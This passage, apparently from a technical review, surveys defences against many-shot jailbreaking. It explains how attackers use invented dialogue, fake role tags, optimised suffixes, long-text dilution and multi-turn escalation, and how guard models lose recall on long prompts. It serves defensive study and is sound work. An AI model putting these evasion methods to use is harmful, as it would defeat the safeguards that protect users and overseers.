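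Price also limits prompt length, but only weakly. When a request to GPT-6.2 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice the usual rate for input and 1.5 times the usual rate for output. At the doubled input rate of $16 per million tokens, a 300,000-token prompt costs $4.80, which would hardly deter a determined attacker.

Limits also differ between models within one product. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for chats with Claude Fable 5.1, 500,000 for Claude Fable 5, and 200,000 for models outside its list. The smallest limit is nearly three times as long as the longest prompts in Anthropic's harmful-help tests. A provider could set a much lower limit for chat and allow long input only in a coding tool, but an attacker would then use the coding tool unless it refused unrelated requests.

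A cap by risk domain would apply only to requests about subjects such as dangerous pathogens. To enforce it, the provider needs a classifier that recognises the subject, and the cap won't apply to any request the classifier misses. The examples in the prompt may not reveal the subject of the final question. When Anthropic filled prompts with examples from every harmful category except deception, the attack elicited deceptive content as effectively as it did with examples of deception. The classifier therefore has to find the harmful question at the end of a long and varied text. The cap would mostly burden biologists who have long papers to analyse.

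Providers can also stop users from supplying the model's side of a conversation. A model keeps no memory between turns, so software that uses it through a programming interface sends the whole conversation with each new message. *A model remembers nothing* (Batitskaia, 2026) points out that anyone can write the model's side of that history, and the model has nothing to check it against. The standard many-shot attack relies on such invented replies. A provider can refuse them by storing each conversation on its own servers and accepting only the user's newest message. But many legitimate applications edit or shorten the history before sending it, and they would have to change.

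When Anthropic ran its experiments, consumer chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users submit invented conversation histories. This restriction blocks only the standard version of the attack, because an attacker can still write a dialogue as text inside an ordinary message. Anthropic tried several formats that departed from the usual user and assistant labels. They shifted the power law's intercept C but left its exponent α about the same, and if anything the attack worked better. Anthropic suggests that these formats may have been unlike anything in the model's safety training.

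Finally, a system can replace old turns with a summary, which developers call compaction. A few sentences could replace hundreds of examples and so remove most of their influence. Developers use compaction mainly to keep long sessions within the context window, and they set the length that triggers it for that purpose. Spletzer (2026), in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now offers to compact at 400,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. An attacker could include more than a thousand examples before reaching that point.

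A lower compaction threshold would not help if the whole attack arrives in one message, since there are no old turns to summarise. In agents such as Pi, the agent program does the compaction, so an attacker who sends requests straight to the model avoids it. A summary can also lose details the user needs. Spletzer accepts the 400,000-token setting as a guardrail but tries to keep sessions under 200,000 tokens so that compaction never starts.

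### Caps in narrow applications

Anthropic considered a cap for its own models and decided against it. The 2024 paper says constraining the context length "impacts model usefulness, and so is undesirable", and the accompanying announcement says Anthropic would prefer a solution that lets users keep the benefits of longer inputs. That judgement seems right for a general-purpose model, because a cap would take away a capability that customers pay for and would not stop short jailbreaks.

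A product with one job can have a lower limit. The bank queries in Bertsch and colleagues' tests average about 27 tokens, including the category label, so a bank could limit a customer's side of a conversation to 1,000 tokens and inconvenience few people. About three examples of 340 tokens would fit within that limit, fewer than had any appreciable effect on Claude 2.0. The limit has to cover the whole conversation, or an attacker could spread the examples over many messages.

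Anthropic mentions that the model behind Microsoft's Bing Chat, a consumer product, drifted into strange behaviour during long conversations before Microsoft restricted its context. The limit was useful even though the behaviour did not require an attacker.

The cap applies only to what customers write, so the bank can still use the rest of the context window for its own instructions and reference documents. This is safe only while outsiders cannot alter those documents. Anthropic warns that an attacker could hide harmful material in something that looks legitimate, such as a textbook, and an operator could then put it in the context window without checking it.

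## Defences that keep the long context window

A provider that wants to keep the full context window can train the model to resist the many-shot attack, or add its own text to the user's prompt. Either way, customers can still submit long documents.

### Training on short versions of the attack

The usual post-training raises the power law's intercept C without lowering its exponent α. Anthropic found this at several stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which suggests that more of the same training would not stop the attack at every prompt length.

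Anthropic then trained models on the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, it built prompts with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, example answers and final question could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations, but the final answer was always harmless. For reinforcement learning, it used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples. A model trained on human preferences penalised harmful answers.

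In both cases, C rose while α and the floor K stayed about the same. Anthropic tested the fine-tuned model on prompts with up to 30 examples, and harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely at much the same rate. Harmless examples eventually had no effect, presumably because the model already gave harmless answers without them. The training changed the model's default behaviour but didn't stop it from picking up a different behaviour from its prompt.

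If K is zero, training that multiplies C by r multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by r^(1/α). For example, if α is 0.5, a tenfold increase in C means the attacker needs a hundred times as many examples. The number is still finite, so a long enough prompt can still fit them.

A short context window may not hold enough examples for the attack to succeed. In the earlier invented case, where α is 0.5, raising C from 8 to 16 is enough to keep the chance of a harmful answer below 1% in a window of 4,000 tokens. A window of one million tokens holds about 2,900 examples of average length, so C would have to rise to about 250 to keep the chance below 1%.

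Even that margin could disappear if the attacker added a second jailbreak technique, or if the next model learned faster from examples. With an exponent α of 0.75, about 200 examples would be enough for the attack. Lowering the exponent would be a more lasting solution. With C still at 8, an α of about 0.07 would protect the whole million-token window. Anthropic concluded that a good solution should lower the exponent or raise the floor, and that its own training experiments had done neither. It left open the possibility that a different kind of fine-tuning could.

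### Fine-tuning combined with cleaned input

One such attempt, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), did change the slope. It combined fine-tuning with input cleaning. Chat models receive a conversation as one long text, in which special tags mark who wrote each part. A provider can strip these tags from anything a user submits, so the user can't use them to pass off invented replies as the model's own. An attacker who knows this can make up other tags, and the experiments included such attacks.

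Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks in which an assistant gave harmful answers or insulted the user, followed by a new question and a proper reply. Half of the attacks used the standard tags and half used invented ones. The other conversations were ordinary chats and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational skills and its ability to learn from examples.

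The tests used three sets of harmful questions and one set of insults. The table gives the percentage of answers that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated appropriate when the prompt was longest. The longest prompts had 28 examples for the third set and 48 for the others. Where the provider cleans the input, the attacker uses invented tags.

| Test set | No defence | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
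|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect cleaning worked as well as it did partly because small models handle unfamiliar tags poorly. A larger model might handle them better, and Anthropic had found that unusual formats, if anything, helped the attack on Claude 2.0. The fine-tuning result is therefore more likely than the cleaning result to hold for large models.

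Fine-tuning also flattened the curve. On three of the four test sets, it became level or rose slightly, so further examples no longer helped the attacker. On the first set of harmful questions, it kept falling, but less steeply. The logarithm of the value per token fell by 0.013 for each doubling of the number of examples with both defences, compared with 0.022 with cleaning alone. Ackerman and Panickssery extended the curve for both defences and estimated that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. The defence would therefore only delay the attack on that test set, since 32,000 tokens is a small part of a current context window.

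Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to the invented tags in their training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may matter too. Anthropic trained on prompts with up to 10 examples and tested on prompts with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful answers and 65 of insults, but tested on no more than 48, so they never tested prompts longer than those seen in training. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models prompts of 128,000 tokens, so a much longer test should be possible. They suggest that if the line did start to fall again, training on longer attacks might be enough to fix it.

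The fine-tuned model lost little on standard tests. It refused fewer harmless requests that look harmful, while still refusing harmful ones. It did as well as before on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt, which suggests that a defence against this attack need not damage in-context learning. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference within the margin of error.

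In long, ordinary conversations, however, judges comparing the models' answers side by side preferred the original model about 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one about 20%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would correct this.

The researchers also tried training the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful replies, so that it would learn to tell them apart from its own. This flattened the lines remarkably well, but they abandoned it because the model might learn the harmful behaviour itself. Their tests with invented tags cover an attacker who knows about the cleaning, but they did not test one who tries to get around the fine-tuning, for instance by adding a second jailbreak technique to the examples.

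### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

Training on long attacks takes a lot of compute, especially when a developer has to search for each one. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked how long the attacks used in training need to be. They studied optimised strings like the one Anthropic tested, added as a suffix to the harmful request. In adversarial training, the developer searches for suffixes that work on the model and trains it to refuse the resulting prompts.

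Their proof concerns a model far simpler than a chatbot, with a single attention layer and none of the usual non-linear steps. The model has to solve a regression problem from examples. Each prompt contains N pairs of a vector xᵢ and a number yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where w is a hidden vector that differs from prompt to prompt, and the model predicts the number that belongs to a new vector x. Its prediction comes down to

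ŷ = (1/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ · (xᵢᵀ W x)

where W is a matrix of trained weights. The attacker appends M further pairs and can move each of their vectors by a distance of up to ε, in whichever direction makes the prediction worst.

The attacker can make all M changes push the prediction the same way, so the squared error they cause grows roughly as M². Training against M_train altered pairs makes the model rely less on its examples, since it shrinks W roughly in proportion to 1/M_train². The squared error depends on the square of W, and therefore on 1/M_train⁴. If the attacker later uses M_test altered pairs, the error is at most

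O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of entries in each vector and O(·) leaves out constant factors. The last term depends on the ratio √M_test / M_train, raised to the fourth power. It stays the same if M_train grows with the square root of M_test, so against attacks 100 times as long, the developer needs training attacks only 10 times as long.

The proof assumes that the number of altered pairs is at most of the same order as N, that ε grows with the square root of d, and that the developer minimises a simplified upper bound on the training loss. The result is only an upper bound on the error. The first term of this bound is as large as the error of a model that ignores its examples and always predicts zero, so the bound can't show that the trained model still learns from its prompt.

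In experiments on real language models, Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the same search method produced the training and test suffixes, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. Training each model took 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes.

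For two other search methods, the relation appeared in only some of the models. For another two, it mostly disappeared because the training had reduced their success almost to zero. Lengthening the training suffixes also did little against a jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Its success rate on Vicuna-7B, one of the five models, fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training on 50-token ones. The trained models gave worse answers to ordinary requests, though judges still rated them close to or above Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

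The search method used in training looks for suffixes that work on a particular model, so it adapts as training changes the model and is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. But the longest suffix, at 120 tokens, is shorter than the average example in the many-shot attack. In the closest equivalent test for many-shot prompts, Anthropic fine-tuned a model on prompts containing up to 10 examples, and the slope did not change. The square-root relation may therefore save developers computing time when training against suffixes, but it gives little reason to expect that training on short many-shot prompts will protect against long ones.

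### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A provider can also add text to each prompt without changing the model. Examples of refusals might teach a model to refuse, just as harmful examples can teach it to comply. Anthropic tested this by putting 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude 2.0, before many-shot prompts. When those prompts contained 205 harmful examples, the attack success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. The paper's main text gives these figures for the deception category, but its appendix describes a test on 256 questions from all categories.

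Adding more refusals might have worked better, but the attacker can always add more harmful examples. Anthropic considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the length of each attack.

Warning the model worked much better. In a paragraph placed before the user's prompt, Anthropic told the model that the question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. Anthropic also added a one-sentence reminder of the model's principles after the prompt. The attack's success rate at 205 examples fell to 2%, and stayed low at every length tested, from 8 examples upwards.

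The added text is short, so processing it takes almost no extra computation. However, Anthropic left measuring the effect on ordinary requests to later work, and a model that has just read a warning about tricks may well refuse more of these requests. Anthropic tested the two warnings only together, so it is unclear whether both are necessary. It also did not test the defence against an attacker who knew the wording and could write a prompt to counter it.

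More recent experiments suggest that the text after the prompt matters most. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* describes a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one harmful question and a short refusal to the end of every prompt. The table shows how the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B changes with the position of the same refusal, for requests from HarmBench.

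| Position of the refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final question | 4.2% |

SafeEnd also reduced the success rate from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o, and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper reports these figures for 32 harmful examples, but elsewhere it gives 39.5% as Qwen's rate with 256, so the rates without the defence are uncertain. With the defence, the rate stayed at or below about 4% in all four models tested with 32 to 256 examples.

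The paper explains this by treating harmful examples as a temporary form of fine-tuning. As their number grew from 1 to 16, the model's internal representation of the final question drifted from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. A refusal, on this account, pushes the representation back. To a first approximation the two effects add up:

total shift ≈ shift from harmful examples + shift from the refusal

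This account does not explain the results in the table, because a sum is the same in any order, but the position of the refusal made a very large difference. A second difficulty is that these models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a refusal placed after the question can't change how the question is represented, only what the model writes next. The simplest explanation is that text just before the answer strongly affects the answer, whatever came earlier.

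SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary performance. Llama-3.1-8B's average score over seven tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one collection rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on another collection rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to the processing time for a prompt with 64 examples.

The defence also reduced the success rate to exactly 0% on every model for two attacks that build up over several turns. This result calls for some caution because an automatic classifier judged the answers. The defence puts the same fixed refusal after every prompt, so an attacker who learns of it can plan for it. The paper leaves such attackers to future work.

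### Choosing refusals to match the request

A fixed set of example refusals may not resemble the jailbreak it has to stop. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) store about 50,000 harmful requests with suitable refusals. For each new prompt, a search model finds the most similar stored requests, and the system puts up to four of them, with their refusals, before the user's text. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the provider can add a few dozen examples of it to the store without retraining the model.

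Chen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts with 50 harmful examples. The average attack success rate fell from 45.4% to 7.4%, while a fixed set of refusals lowered it only to 20.3%. Results with the defence varied widely between models, with a rate of 0.5% on Llama 3.1 and 14% on Qwen.

They then added 100 examples each of three other jailbreaks to the store, as a provider might after discovering them. The jailbreaks' average success rates fell from 13.3% to 0%, from 53.4% to 20.4%, and from 58.3% to 9.7%. The search model usually found the right examples. For two of the three jailbreaks, it needed only 8 to 16 stored examples to find them in the whole collection almost every time. A model can therefore comply with a jailbreak even when its context includes refusals of the same technique.

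Average scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed by about one percentage point or less. In programming, Llama 3.1 dropped from 61.6% to 57.3%, while Qwen rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. These tests don't measure how often the system refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which matters because several refusals precede every user's prompt.

Retrieval takes much more memory and time than a fixed warning. The search model needed 29 GB of graphics memory, which nearly doubled the total, and a standard set of knowledge questions took 81 seconds to process instead of 49. Chen and colleagues consider this manageable but acknowledge it could be a problem for services with very heavy traffic.

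Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks that improve a prompt over repeated attempts. Average success fell from 33.3% to 15.9% for one and from 29.8% to 10.1% for the other. Neither attack was designed to get around the store of refusals. An attacker who knew about the store could look for wording unlike anything in it, and they accept that the defence may be less effective against very unfamiliar jailbreaks. Fifty examples is also short for a many-shot attack. The retrieved refusals come at the start of the prompt, where SafeEnd's refusal had the least effect, and a longer attack would put them even further from the final question.

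### Defences that do not fade with distance

Safety instructions can become less effective as more text separates them from a jailbreak, even when that text is harmless. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, safety instructions at the start of its prompt and a jailbreak at the end. With nothing in between, the instructions protected the model well. The protection weakened as more text from old books was added between them, until the model with instructions did worse than the same model without them.

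Repeating the instructions near the end of the prompt might help, as it seems to have done in Anthropic's test. Lowet and Kurzeja instead moved the defence out of the prompt and into small add-ons that act on the model at every token. For training data, Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI system follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have. A second collection, similar in form, followed a handbook on careful work that had no ethical content. None of the documents contained a jailbreak or a harmful request.

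One version of the add-on is a set of small changes to the model's weights. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one set on each collection and subtracted the second from the first, which removes effects of style and format that the two have in common:

W_new = W + α · (ΔW_constitution − ΔW_control)

Here α is the strength of the defence, unrelated to the exponent of the power law. A provider can raise α for a suspicious conversation and lower it afterwards without retraining the model.

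The add-ons kept their effect as the prompt grew longer. Against attacks over several turns, in which an attacking model adjusts to each reply, they lowered the success rate by about 30 percentage points. Instructions in the prompt helped much less. In three other model families, the benefits were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

This protection impairs ordinary use more than a warning does. At the standard strength, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and the model became worse at programming and using software tools, though not at mathematics or general knowledge. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The long prompts contained book text instead of examples of harmful behaviour, so the experiments do not show whether such an add-on would slow the learning that makes the many-shot attack work.

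## Screening the prompt before generation

An input filter screens a prompt separately, before the target model generates a response. Warnings, added refusals and further training instead rely on the target model to decide whether to answer. The filters that use the least compute calculate a single number from the text, while the most compute-intensive defences of this kind run the target model several times on altered copies of the prompt.

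### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter detects optimised strings, which usually look like gibberish, by measuring how badly a language model predicts the text. For a prompt of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

If the model assigns every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The provider chooses a threshold and blocks any prompt with a higher perplexity.

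Because the formula averages over the whole prompt, a short added string can have little effect on the perplexity of a long prompt. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 20, and each of the 20 tokens in the added string has a probability of 1 in 5,000. Appending the string to a 40-token request raises the prompt's perplexity from 20 to 126, but appending it to 2,000 tokens of ordinary text raises the perplexity only to 21.

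A windowed filter avoids this by computing the perplexity of each short stretch of text separately. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested plain and windowed filters against strings that the attacker had also optimised for low perplexity. These strings almost always got past the plain filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one.

Neither version stops fluent prompts. Role-play stories in ordinary English and many-shot prompts made of readable dialogue are about as predictable as honest requests. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested a plain perplexity filter against nine kinds of jailbreak. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unaltered request in a public collection of harmful requests. The filter let through 62% of the prompts with optimised strings and every prompt of the other eight kinds.

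Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar pattern for attacks hidden in emails. The filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones. It may still be worth having because a model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes the prompt, so the filter can add almost no computation.

### Guard models

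To catch fluent prompts, a filter has to respond to their meaning. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B, and later guard models followed its design. Llama Guard's input contains a safety policy, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's or the assistant's messages, and the required output format. The policy is a numbered list of categories, such as criminal planning, that describes what each one forbids and allows. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that apply. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as a score, so a provider can choose its own threshold for blocking.

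Inan and colleagues used 13,997 labelled prompts and answers, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated from the policy in the input and changed the label to "safe". This trained the guard to apply whatever policy its input contains, so a provider can change the policy without retraining the guard.

Later developers used far more data. According to *TRACE* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) had 1.19 million training examples and YuFeng-XGuard (2026) had 2.8 million. Developers also add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so that the guard does not just learn to react to certain words. Qwen3Guard's developers, for example, paired requests about making bombs with requests about making cakes. Nearly half of HaloGuard 1.0's 1.26 million training prompts are harmless ones on sensitive subjects, according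 to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026).

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies forbid and others allow. To assign it, the developers trained strict and lenient models on one half of the data, used them to label the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). They labelled an example "controversial" when the strict and lenient models disagreed. A provider can block these prompts (strict mode) or allow them (loose mode), so the label works like a threshold with two settings.

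Researchers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Whether strict or loose mode scores higher depends on which prompts a test set labels unsafe. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat.

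In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compared their small guard with six larger ones on five sets of prompts. They measured delay for three of the guards in the table.

| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1 | Delay, 64 tokens | Delay, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 | not measured | not measured |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 88.7 | 426 ms | 486 ms |
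| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | not measured | not measured |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | not measured | not measured |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | not measured | not measured |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 85 ms | 314 ms |

GLiGuard is fast partly because it scores all its labels in a single pass, whereas Qwen3Guard generates its verdict token by token. ShieldGemma is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard but faster, because it generates only one token.

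Delay also depends heavily on hardware and software. *RealGuard* (2026) reports averages of 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds for guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, although each wrote about 15 tokens per verdict. Such differences can determine which guard a company uses. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for protecting agents, reports that a model with a median delay of 95 milliseconds was acceptable, while one that took 150 exceeded the target.

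### Unfamiliar prompts

A guard can do well on public test sets but much worse on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and WildGuard's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

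Some guards score worse on the new prompts partly because the two sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts. The public set includes hundreds of harmless prompts, whereas 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores much worse on the new set. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught only about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in either set. The different proportions do not explain Qwen3Guard's drop. By the same calculation, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones.

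Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. Young could not separate these explanations. Young also wrote the new prompts, and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to work. Overlap with training data does not always raise recall much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) removed a category of attacks that overlapped with its training data from one test, and recall fell only from 80.6% to 78.4%.

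Guard models are language models, so a prompt can also divert them from their task. Two guards in Young's test sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. One of them, Nemotron-Safety-8B, did this in 13.6% of its responses.

### Long prompts

The tests above mostly use short prompts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful passages inside neutral text from Wikipedia and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The longest inputs come to about 44,000 tokens, less than 5% of a million-token window. Averaged over 15 guard configurations, recall (the share of harmful inputs flagged) fell by 50 percentage points. The table gives recall for some of the guards.

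| Guard model | 256 words | About 1,000 | About 4,000 | About 16,000 | About 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83% | 78% | 70% | 50% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

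PolyGuard and WildGuard have similar F1 scores on short prompts, but at 4,000 words PolyGuard still flags most harmful inputs, while WildGuard flags very few. A provider that accepts long documents therefore can't rely on short-prompt scores alone to choose a guard.

To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the input with copies of the harmful passage. Average recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the space. Most of the loss therefore comes from the harmful passage being a small part of the input. Attention weights determine how much each part of the text contributes to the model's next computation. In the six guards they examined more closely, the share of attention going to the harmful passage at the point of decision fell by a factor of three to five.

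A simple remedy is to cut the prompt into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each one, and block the prompt if the guard flags any chunk. With chunk sizes based on input length, the six guards' average recall on many-shot prompts rose from 74% to 100%. YuFeng-XGuard's recall rose the most, from 11% to 100%. On the uncut prompts, 88% of its outputs were not valid verdicts, because it had followed the pattern of the examples in the prompt.

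Chunking requires more computation because the guard must reprocess its instructions with every chunk. A 32,768-word prompt makes 128 chunks of 256 words, and a full million-token window makes about 2,900. False positives can also accumulate. If each harmless chunk had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the guard, the guard would block 12% of harmless prompts with 128 chunks and 95% of those with 2,900. Real errors are not independent, but a guard for very long prompts still needs an extremely low error rate per chunk.

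### Erase-and-check

Chunking gives no guarantee, because an attacker may find added text that makes the guard miss the chunk containing the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a procedure that does give a guarantee for a limited class of attacks. It can use any filter that labels text as harmful or harmless. To protect against a suffix of up to *d* tokens, it applies the filter to the whole prompt, then to the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to *d* tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt.

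Suppose the filter recognises a certain burglary request, P, and an attacker adds a suffix, α, that makes the filter miss it. As long as the suffix has no more than *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly P, which the filter recognises. This works for every possible suffix of that length, including ones that nobody has found yet. If 1 stands for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", then on average over a set of harmful requests

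E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[filter(P)] for every α of at most d tokens

A provider can therefore find the filter's minimum detection rate under attack by testing it on plain requests alone. In the 2023 experiments, that minimum was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned classifier, though the DistilBERT figure comes from only 120 requests.

The guarantee covers only text that the attacker adds. If the attacker rewords the request or turns it into a story, deleting tokens does not bring back the original.

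The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add text. A suffix of up to *d* tokens requires d + 1 checks. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere in a prompt of *n* tokens, the procedure has to try about *n* starting points and *d* lengths, or roughly n·d deletions. For *k* separate blocks, the number grows as (n·d)^k. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the prompt, the procedure has to try every set of up to *d* tokens, and the number grows as n^d.

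| What the attacker adds | 100-token prompt | 10,000-token prompt | 1,000,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens | 2,000 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | 4 million | 40 billion | 400 trillion |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 1.3 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10³³ |

Each check also takes longer on a longer prompt, because the filter has to reprocess nearly all of it. With a single inserted block of fixed maximum length, the total number of tokens processed grows with the square of the prompt length. Even on the short prompts in the experiments, DistilBERT needed 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

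A larger context window also lets the attacker add more text, so *d* has to grow. If the start and end of the examples are unknown, the procedure would need about 2.5 billion checks to be certain of isolating the final question in a many-shot prompt of 70,000 tokens.

More checks also create more chances to block a harmless prompt. For example, erasing the end of "How do I get into a house if I've lost my keys?" leaves "How do I get into a house". Erase-and-check still passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the procedure had to consider insertions. DistilBERT did better, probably because its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts.

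Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions without the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of optimised suffixes in under 0.03 seconds. Another version repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harm score. It caught 94% of the suffixes after nine rounds, in under 0.06 seconds. The number of checks grows in proportion to prompt length, so a million-token prompt would still need millions of them.

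### Randomised copies

Optimised jailbreak strings tend to stop working after small changes. In *SmoothLLM* (2023), altering 10% of a string's characters could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%. The SmoothLLM defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the guarded model on all of them. It then combines the results, typically by a vote on whether the answers are jailbroken, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes.

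Processing ten copies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer. Running them in parallel limits the delay but not the total work, and the model has to process any long document in the prompt ten times. Erase-and-check, by comparison, repeats only a small filter.

Wang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of optimised strings on Llama-3-8B from 13% to 2%. But the average success rate across all nine jailbreaks rose from 24% to 30%, mainly because one multi-turn attack went from 23% to 89%. They suggest that the defence works mostly on optimised strings. That would explain why it doesn't help against other attacks, but not why the average rose. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a variant that rewrites each copy while keeping its meaning, to cover more kinds of jailbreak, though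 it still has to run the model on several copies.

### Harm that the prompt alone does not show

Some conversations become harmful so gradually that no single message looks dangerous. In X-Teaming, one of the attacks Wang and colleagues tested, an attacking model adapts its messages over several turns. The attack succeeded 91% of the time with no filter, and 91% to 96% of the time when Llama Guard, WildGuard or GuardReasoner screened the prompts.

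A provider can give the guard the entire conversation at every turn, but a long conversation dilutes the harmful part. When Chen, Wu and Hu surrounded the harmful text with real chats instead of Wikipedia articles, six guards' average recall fell from 69% at 256 words to 27% at about 32,000.

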